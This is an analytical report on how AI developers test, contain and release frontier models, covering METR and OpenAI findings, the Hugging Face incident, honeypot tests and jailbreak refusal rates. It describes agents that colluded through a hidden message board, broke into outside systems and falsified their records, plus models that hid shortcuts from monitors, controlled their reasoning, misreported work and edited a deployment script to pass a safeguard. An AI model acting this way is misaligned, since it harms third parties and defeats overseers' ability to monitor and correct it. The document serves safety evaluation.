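Changes to the model can make earlier results useless. OpenAI trains and tunes some classifiers separately for each model because they read the model's internal activity, which has different patterns in each one. Refusal rates can also differ between closely related models. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that had the same types of data and training as GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2%, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%, so Astra's result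 would have been a poor estimate for the other two.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, suggests that a developer repeat the full capability evaluation when it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. It also suggests repeating the evaluation at least every six months, since better prompts and tools can improve a model without new training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's earlier example, it takes about seven and a half months to quadruple (log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.63 years), so the six-month limit comes first. If it grows 81-fold a year, it would quadruple in less than four months, before the six-month limit.

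A developer can skip much more testing for a model that does not advance the frontier. According to the Forum, comparing benchmark scores takes only days and is often enough for such a model. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, but not those with specialised abilities, such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anthropic omits some uplift trials, which fits this approach. The Forum considers these trials too expensive to run for every model and suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk.

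It is harder to justify skipping tests of safeguards and everyday behaviour. A cheaper model may have more users, and its refusals may be weaker, as they are in GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High but not Critical in biology and cybersecurity, so it gave them the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 models. It still ran new tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health conversations and safety for users under 18.

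### Why release is too late for the first gate

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that developers and outside evaluators were focusing too much on the moment of release. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who use them, but an AI model can harm the public before it is released. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and a misaligned agent can sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while working for its developer.

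These dangers also differ in how easily they can be ended. A developer can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff from using it, but once the model exists, its weights can be stolen even if nobody runs it. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before there is a product to sell.

METR called testing before release probably necessary but not sufficient. It asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted better forecasts of what a model would be able to do, so developers could avoid training models their protections could not handle.

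OpenAI used a gate of this kind before it let its staff use Astra widely. It restricted use of the model and ran alignment tests, which it called "blocking" because staff had to wait until the model passed. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, so the company could not have left this work until just before release.

Developers can reasonably reply that internal use is one of the best ways to learn about a model. OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' use of Astra on the system it had built for its own staff. This is a good argument for starting with a few closely watched users, but not for giving an untested agent access to the whole company.

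METR has also begun to investigate what models could do at this stage, through an exercise that tests the company's defences as much as the model. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview recorded in May 2026, describes a red teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic for a METR project. The red teamer had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to run an unauthorised AI inside the company without getting caught.

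### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident, the agents did the damage during an evaluation, which showed that even a check required before internal use can come too late. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. On 8 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, the hacking test, with tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 eventually used this unsanctioned message board.

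Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended. The agents began looking for another way to get a passing score. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

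The agents already knew how to produce the answers the test required, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Testing one agent at a time could easily have missed this, because the agents influenced each other and together did things that METR thinks they probably could not have done alone.

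Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out more extensive falsification. Evaluators therefore need a test record that the model cannot access.

METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened before and after. Agents first left messages for each other during training in May, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people who led the response did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and within days the agents were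 communicating again. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards in its customer products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove refusals and classifiers, which would lower the score, but not to leave out monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without preventing it from solving the task. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may be optimistic, since the company made it after studying the incident, but even a few hours' warning could have prevented the attack.

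Checking the tasks might also have helped. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Proving that a hacking task is impossible can be hard, but evaluators could have given the agents an acceptable way to stop, or run the unsolved tasks separately under closer supervision.

### Rules for containing a test

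After the incident, OpenAI introduced stricter rules for training and testing its models:

- Agents work in more isolated environments, and a breach of one service should not by itself give them access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Monitors must read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models like Astra, this applies to all use with tools.
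- Serious alerts go directly to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Clearer rules determine when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Restarting a run after an incident should require the same kind of approval as starting a dangerous run. Better isolation alone would not have solved the problem that arose in early July, when OpenAI repaired the technical fault and resumed the tests before the people in charge understood why the fault mattered.

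Hundreds of agents working at once can do a lot in thirty minutes, and OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually stop a run automatically. The rules also depend heavily on reading the models' reasoning, but Astra is better than earlier models at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning. Isolation therefore has to work even when the monitor misses something.

Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. An agent can acquire new abilities during a long task, and each change should lead evaluators to reconsider which tools it may use and whether the task should continue. By this standard, evaluators should have reconsidered the whole evaluation when an agent first connected to the internet unexpectedly.

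Evaluators can also run a test without real systems. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside targets, other language models simulated every tool response, and Astra could not reach a real network. For its own tests of Astra, OpenAI used a newer version of ExploitGym that stayed offline throughout each run. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers recommends security controls for dangerous evaluations.

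It is sensible to run the first tests of a new model offline and add real tools only when a result depends on them. The developer then knows more about how the agent behaves before taking the greater risk. Containment can make a test less informative, because an agent without internet access may fail at something it could do with a search engine, and errors in a simulated network may show the agent that it is being tested. The developer may therefore have to wait a few more days to learn the model's full ability.

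### GPT-6 Astra by date

Astra's evaluations reached a critical stage just as OpenAI was tightening its rules, although Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced the main steps in less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests |
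| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Training resumed under stricter rules, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | A precaution became a formal finding, and OpenAI set out who would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first |
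| 3 September | Began the release | Selected organisations got access first, and monitoring for misaligned actions extended to use outside the company |

OpenAI acted quickly on the first results. On 7 August, it said that the evaluations came from the past few days and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the government about its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

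The formal finding on 1 September had less effect than the warning 25 days earlier. OpenAI was already applying protections suited to a Critical model, so it did not have to stop everything when the evidence became stronger. It used the 25 days to test those protections and gather evidence from real software. If it had waited for certainty, Astra would have spent that time under weaker controls.

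The restart on 28 August concerned the next models more than the one OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place for the run. This is the right time for such a check, because the run could produce a more capable model than Astra. METR's template would go further by requiring the developer to argue, before training a leading model any further, that the next stage would not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. An outside party would have to approve the argument.

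OpenAI did not follow an ideal order. Staff were already working with Astra when the evaluations led the company to impose its strictest controls. Some outside testing also continued after the decision to release the model. When the system card was published, the UK AI Security Institute was still investigating how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its attacks.

### Releasing in stages

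Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers using the API would get access "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more approved defenders later.

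One purpose of this order was to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities before ordinary users got the model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The delay was only a few days, which is very little time to find a serious flaw, repair it and distribute the fix. The restrictions on what ordinary users could do with Astra probably protected more systems than the delay did.

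Gradual release also lets a developer learn from its first users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this works best when harm builds up gradually and the developer can quickly change or withdraw the model. Gradual release offers little protection against a sudden catastrophe, and it doesn't help once the developer has published the weights.

For the same reason, a company should not treat the first stage as a substitute for tests it has not finished. The Forum does allow developers to continue detailed assessments during a limited release if the safeguards are strong enough for any result those assessments might produce. For example, if evaluators do not yet know whether a model is High or Critical, the developer could give a few trusted organisations access only with Critical safeguards in place.

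Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next. A developer might widen access only if it has reviewed a certain number of tasks, found no severe misbehaviour and repaired any serious jailbreak. Without such a condition, the developer widens access on a schedule, and what happens with the first users doesn't affect the decision.

OpenAI now monitors Astra's use of tools outside the company and can pause or end a conversation when it detects a severe problem. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not approve each action beforehand, so an agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the system cannot connect separate steps into one task or stop the task automatically. These gaps are a reason to extend access more slowly to customers who run agents through such requests.

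Checks after release can find problems that earlier checks didn't. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. New products need their own tests even when they use an existing model. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. An agent that is always on has more chances to make a mistake, and people will watch fewer of its actions.

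### How much time testers get

Outside testers had little time with Astra. Apollo Research had three days, but it could run large numbers of tests with Astra's written reasoning visible on only two of them. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

The Frontier Model Forum estimated in 2025 that evaluators need from a few days to a couple of weeks after receiving a model to test it for the skills attackers lack. They would need longer if the results were surprising, or if they sought further expert advice or simulated an attack. SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra were therefore close to a normal schedule, while Apollo's three days were at the very short end for a model that often recognised it was being tested.

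METR's investigation at OpenAI shows what extra time can reveal. OpenAI and METR had planned for two days on site, but the investigators returned twice and spent six days there in total. At first they thought a name in many of the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. On their unplanned third visit, they learned that it usually referred to an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others.

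Running steps side by side saves time, but a serious finding can still delay the launch. Suppose that full elicitation takes 14 days, attacks on the safeguards take 10, outside testing takes 14 and the final review takes three. These steps take 41 days one after another, or 17 if the first three run together. Now suppose that red teamers report a serious jailbreak on day 10, engineers need five days to repair it and the red teamers need another ten to test the repair. The review cannot begin until day 25, and the total rises to 28 days. A developer that promises a launch after 17 days is therefore assuming that the tests will find nothing serious.

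There are good arguments for short cycles. Defenders want the best tools before attackers get similar ones, and rivals may release a comparable model with weaker protections. A small improvement on a well-tested model does not need months of study. The Forum recommends matching the depth of testing to the size of the expected change, which is reasonable as long as evaluators also compare each model with a fixed baseline.

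Delays cost money, but so do accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The estimates exclude the cost to Hugging Face, research delays and the work of rebuilding OpenAI's security.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Axios adds that market pressure will partly determine how long companies allow. This is better than a delay in which nobody learns anything, but a company in a hurry can easily persuade itself that it has had enough time. Developers could guard against this by guaranteeing outside testers a minimum period with the release candidate and giving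 them earlier snapshots to prepare their tests.

Developers could also decide beforehand what happens if an evaluation is not finished in time. Under METR's template, a developer has four weeks from the start of a full capability evaluation to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If it cannot, it halts frontier development until it can. This deadline gives the developer a reason to provide the staff, access and computing power that testers need, whereas a deadline usually puts pressure on the testers themselves.

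## How do the findings change the model and its release?

Time set aside for testing is useful only if the developer can act on the results. The developer can hold the model back, as OpenAI did in late September 2026 when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. More often, developers repair the model or change the safeguards around it, then test again.

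### From a failed test to a permanent one

Suppose the agent that pays invoices pays eight of 200 forgeries in a test, a failure rate of 4%. The engineers should first read the record of each case, because the test may be flawed. OpenAI did this after a monitor missed some of what GPT-6 Astra had done in one set of tasks, and most of the misses turned out to come from flaws in the test. For example, Astra had sometimes relied on approval from a later message that the monitor could not see.

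If the failures are real, the engineers can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They might find that all eight forgeries arrived as replies in an existing email conversation with a supplier, and that the agent stops the same invoices when they arrive in a new message. In that case, the agent probably accepts whatever appears in an existing conversation. Engineers who skipped this step might make the agent stop genuine invoices too, which would delay payments to honest suppliers.

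The company could require an employee to approve any change of bank details. The model's developer could train later versions on conversations that a fraudster has taken over. Either fix needs a retest with new forgeries, because an agent that catches the original eight may have learned to recognize only those eight. An agent that still missed 4% of forgeries would have a 44% chance of catching all 20 in a test of 20 (0.96^20), but only a 0.03% chance of catching all 200 in a test of 200. The retest should also include genuine invoices to check that the agent still pays them.

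Finally, the engineers add the original failures to a regression test, which they run on every later version to check that old faults have not returned. OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods on Astra and also ran its latest automated attackers against the model. The new attacks were necessary because a regression test covers only known faults. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, which reports on an article OpenAI published in December 2026, adds that models can learn to recognise the patterns in repeated tests.

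### Where to put the fix

The cause of a failure largely determines where a developer should fix it.

| Place | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model lacks knowledge or judgment that it needs in many situations | Slow, and it may change other behaviour |
| Reward and grading | Training has rewarded the wrong thing, such as a false claim of finished work | The model may learn to satisfy the grader instead |
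| Refusal boundary | The model understands a request but helps with too much | It refuses more legitimate work near the boundary |
| Instructions and permissions | The fault depends on one product or one tool | A customer may remove the instructions or grant wider permissions |
| Classifiers | The danger has a recognisable form and the developer needs to respond quickly | They miss unfamiliar forms, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without them |
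| Access rules | The same ability is valuable to some users and dangerous in the hands of others | Legitimate users without approval lose out |
| Monitoring | Harm becomes visible only over many steps, or a rare fault remains after other repairs | It may detect the harm too late |

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces allow a rough comparison between training and instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tasks, or 8.0% when OpenAI gave it the confirmation policy, which tells the model to get confirmation before important actions. Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take more care, caused one in 3.4% of tasks without the policy and 3.0% with it. Training seems to have reduced unwanted outcomes more than the instructions did, although the two models also differ in other ways. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with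 it. The policy may not help when a model does not detect that it is disclosing something.

Changing the reward to encourage one good habit may weaken another. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on tasks, which OpenAI calls laziness, less often than its predecessor. But it turned to outside tools without permission and reported less reliably on what it had done. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within the assigned task and continuing "even when it hits friction".

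Developers can sometimes improve both capability and safety. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* describes GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released soon after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It was more capable than GPT-6 Sol, yet its failure rate in a safety test of computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%, and the share of cases in which it tried to get around warnings fell from 64.4% to 23.5%. OpenAI planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse. Until it knows the cause, another attempt to make a model more persistent could produce the same fault.

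### Before and after: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had greatly strengthened the classifiers and other protections around the model. With Astra, it put more effort into the model's own refusals, and the refusal rate on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts the company considers higher risk. This spares most users the extra refusals, but an attacker with a new account may not yet be classed as higher risk.

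Some of the changes between the two models were not improvements. The following results are for the models without the classifiers and monitoring in OpenAI's products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Safe responses in a test of cybersecurity chats | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
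| Harmless biology requests not needlessly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Instructions about written reasoning followed, at similar length | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra's score on cybersecurity chats was slightly lower than Sol's, even though it resisted jailbreaks much better. Training a model to recognise an attack does not necessarily improve its judgment about a plainly worded request. In biology, OpenAI improved safety with a small increase in needless refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2% of harmless requests.

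The last row is a warning sign, because OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on the written reasoning that Astra can now control.

### The regression in GPT-6.2

In November, OpenAI's first tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol showed that both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. The company adjusted their refusal boundaries before launch. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on riskier cybersecurity requests, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted work. At launch, only a small group of approved defenders could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

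Making the model refuse more borderline requests is a sensible fix for a problem that appears shortly before launch. Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as a borderline one, so the model will also refuse some of these. But developers can make this fix without learning why resistance to jailbreaks fell, and the same weakness may return in the next model. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated and wishes OpenAI were more curious about scores that get worse.

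The drop in resistance also mattered more because an attacker who got past the safeguards would now have a more dangerous model to use. On the recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models with another problem unsolved. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and the company said it was investigating. It had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model reported inaccurately on its work. On most other alignment tests, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which may be why OpenAI released them. Readers would need the rates of inaccurate reporting for both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to judge whether the newer model was clearly better or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

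### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic used its findings to give different users different access to a model. It first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. In June, it released the next model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 kept the advanced cybersecurity and biology abilities for approved users, while Claude Fable 5 was for everyone else and had classifiers to block the most dangerous uses.

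Releasing the model in a single form would have served one group of users badly. A defender might need the same help as an attacker, and the wording of the request may not reveal who is asking. Checks on the user can provide information that no classifier could get from the text.

The split makes published scores easy to misread. The comparison table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on the hacking test ExploitGym. According to a footnote, that score comes from Mythos, described there as Fable with fewer safeguards, so an ordinary Fable customer should not expect the same help. OpenAI also left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry because the models refused most of the questions. A chemist without approval for Mythos may therefore lose a lot of legitimate help.

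Dividing access does not make the weights less dangerous. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in the protections around them, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. A developer that divides access this way must therefore secure the public model's weights as carefully as the restricted model's.

### When training removes only the symptom

A developer who trains a model to pass a failed test may teach it to hide the fault. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut on 20% of tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning in 90% of those cases. A grader that reads the reasoning will flag 18% of tasks (0.20 × 0.90). If training penalises each flag, the model can lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or mentioning fewer of them.

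| | Takes a shortcut | Mentions it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After training, fault reduced | 7.8% | 90% | 7% |
| After training, fault hidden | 20% | 35% | 7% |

The grader gives the same result in the last two rows, so the developer cannot tell from the score whether the model has improved.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty had worked. Google uses the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

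A developer can still penalise a bad action that it detects by other means, such as checking which files an agent changed. It can also reserve a monitor for measurement and never use its verdicts as a reward, so the model gets no direct benefit in training from fooling the monitor.

A model's reasoning may become less informative even if training doesn't directly penalise it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's ability to control that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating the cause. It has promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline further beyond a certain limit, unless it has new ways to show that their good behaviour generalises. GPT-6.2 Astra was then better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so OpenAI should say where the limit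 is.

Training can also produce a large improvement that is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to reason about general rules against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

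The researchers used general rules and a varied set of tests, so the models had probably learned more than how to answer a few test questions. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. The thirtyfold reduction is therefore good evidence that the training changed behaviour in tests, but weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

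In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz objects more broadly to repairing failures one by one. OpenAI had taken an unreleased internal model offline after serious misbehaviour and built new safeguards. He praised that decision but argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb", because a model willing to get around restrictions to finish its task will find other ways to do so as it becomes more capable.

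This is a good objection to relying on patches, but developers still need them. Closing a known gap prevents harm today, and several related failures can help researchers find a common cause. OpenAI agrees that monitoring cannot replace alignment and wants future models to behave well enough that monitoring never has to intervene.

### Tests and attackers kept out of training

To find out whether a fix works beyond the cases used in training, developers need held-out tests, which are tests that played no part in the fix. A test no longer qualifies if the developer uses its scores to choose between snapshots of the model, even if its tasks were kept out of the training data. Suppose ten snapshots all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each attempts the same 200 tasks. They would average ten failures, but the luckiest would typically have only five or six. If the developer chose that snapshot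 and published its score, the reported improvement would be mostly luck. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen snapshot on new tasks.

Developers can also hold out attackers from training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from a held-out attacker. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 83% of those from the held-out one. OpenAI also used held-out attackers in its multi-turn tests and says they were quite different from the ones in training. Astra's better results on those tests suggest that it didn't simply memorise the attacks it was trained on.

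An even clearer separation comes from writing a test after training has ended. On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to explain how the alignment tests related to training:

- OpenAI wrote the tests of respect for warnings and for the automated reviewer after Astra had finished training.
- It built the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident. It did not create honeypot environments for training to target this test or to reproduce the incident.
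- Its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, so the honeypot was meant to test whether that lesson carried over.

The clarification rules out training on the test itself but not on similar tasks, and outsiders can't judge how similar those tasks are without seeing them. A newly written test also loses some of its value once the developer has used it. OpenAI has since run updated versions of these tests on other models, and it will need new scenarios if it uses the results to guide later training.

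New test scenarios should differ in more than names and wording. If a model has learned not to tamper with a grading script, the next test might involve an expense system or a locked medical record. OpenAI's AI auditors can help find such cases. РБК-Украина notes that the auditors' findings depend on their access and computing power, and do not show how common a problem is in real use.

### The honeypot test

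In an ExploitGym task, a model proves that it has broken into its target by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. For the honeypot test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest tasks and hid a second flag in one of two surrounding services. Reaching this flag took about as much effort as an easier ExploitGym task, but attacking the service was outside the assignment. This recreated the temptation behind the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass.

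GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted services in more than half of the runs, and Astra never did. Astra's record is more impressive because it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed while an easier route was available. Astra also considered seeking help less often. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with fewer than 4% of Astra's.

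OpenAI has published several different figures for Sol:

| Document, 2026 | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Safety announcement, 1 September | Attempts to access the planted targets | 56% |
| System card, 3 September | Substantial attacks on them | 55.4% |
| Launch announcement, 3 September | Runs that "went beyond the authorized target" | 48.2% |
| System card appendix, 22 September | Attempts, in an updated test | 59.6% |
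| System card appendix, 22 September | Successful attacks, in the updated test | 53.0% |

The 56% figure probably counts attempts and the 48% figure successes. The gap is similar in the updated test, at 6.6 percentage points compared with 7.2. OpenAI also seems to use a narrower count for the automated reviewer in its launch announcement. The announced rate for Sol is 0.29%, close to the 0.3% of runs in which Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup, but Sol tried to get past a refusal in 5% of runs. OpenAI does not explain the difference, so this is an inference. Attempts are the better measure of a model's propensity, because a model that tries and fails has still ignored the limit.

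*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, questions the honeypot result because Astra may have known it was in a test. The models' written reasoning partly answers this objection. When Astra reasoned about how it was being tested, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, yet often attacked it, so suspicion alone did not stop Sol. But Astra may have recognised the honeypot without saying so in its written reasoning.

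### Evidence that a fix generalises

The UK AI Security Institute's results are a more serious challenge. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on outside open-source software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, although Astra had performed much better than Sol on the honeypot test. Astra's rate is well above the 60 in 499 runs (about 12%) in OpenAI's card, so the two figures must cover different sets of runs.

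Astra's greater ability may explain part of the reversal, because Sol may have attempted attacks it failed to complete. The two tests also tempt a model in different ways. Training against cheating might teach Astra to leave a test's own infrastructure alone without teaching it to leave other people's systems alone. In a subset of the institute's runs chosen because violations were more likely, Astra considered the task's limits every time and still often broke them, so those violations were not simply oversights.

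OpenAI's own tests also suggest that the improvement is real but incomplete. Astra did better than Sol in the tests of warnings and in the replayed coding tasks, but it still failed some of them. In one coding task, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed emergency changes. When a safeguard blocked the deployment, Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception. This behavior could not have been predicted from the honeypot result alone.

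To test whether a fix generalises, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in the fix, then compare them on tasks in a field the fix did not cover. For example, it could penalise unauthorised actions in coding and office work, then test both copies on cybersecurity. If the repaired copy attempted fewer unauthorised actions, that would be good evidence that the fix generalises, especially if outside testers had written the tasks and the difference remained in runs where the models showed no sign of knowing they were being tested. The developer should count violations from the actions themselves, so that a model cannot improve its score by writing less.

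The improvement should also last through further training and appear in real use. РБК-Украина reports that, in recent OpenAI research, models that reasoned more about how they were graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Developers should therefore compare test results with real use for each repaired fault, and investigate a large difference in either direction before using the same test to approve another model.

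## Who checks the developer's assessment?

The company that wants to release a model usually chooses the tests, sets the pass marks, writes up the results and decides whether they are good enough. Outsiders can check parts of this work, but mostly with access the company has agreed to give them.

### The decision inside the company

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Executives with a product to launch therefore take part in the final release decision at all three companies.

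Giving an internal safety committee a binding veto would make its warnings harder to ignore, but the committee would still not be independent because its members work for the company and may own shares in it.

How a developer words its findings matters as much as which tests it chooses. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold for automated AI research also uses a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same risk report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator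 implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public wording accurately put the estimate below 2, but readers couldn't tell from it that the figure was 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Developers can reply that nobody else knows enough to assess their models. They have the helpful-only models, the training records and the engineers who can tell a broken test from a dangerous model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

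This is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests, but not for them to be the only judges of the results. Anthropic accepts this. It wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know, and it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it remains responsible for its models' safety.

### What outside testers do before release

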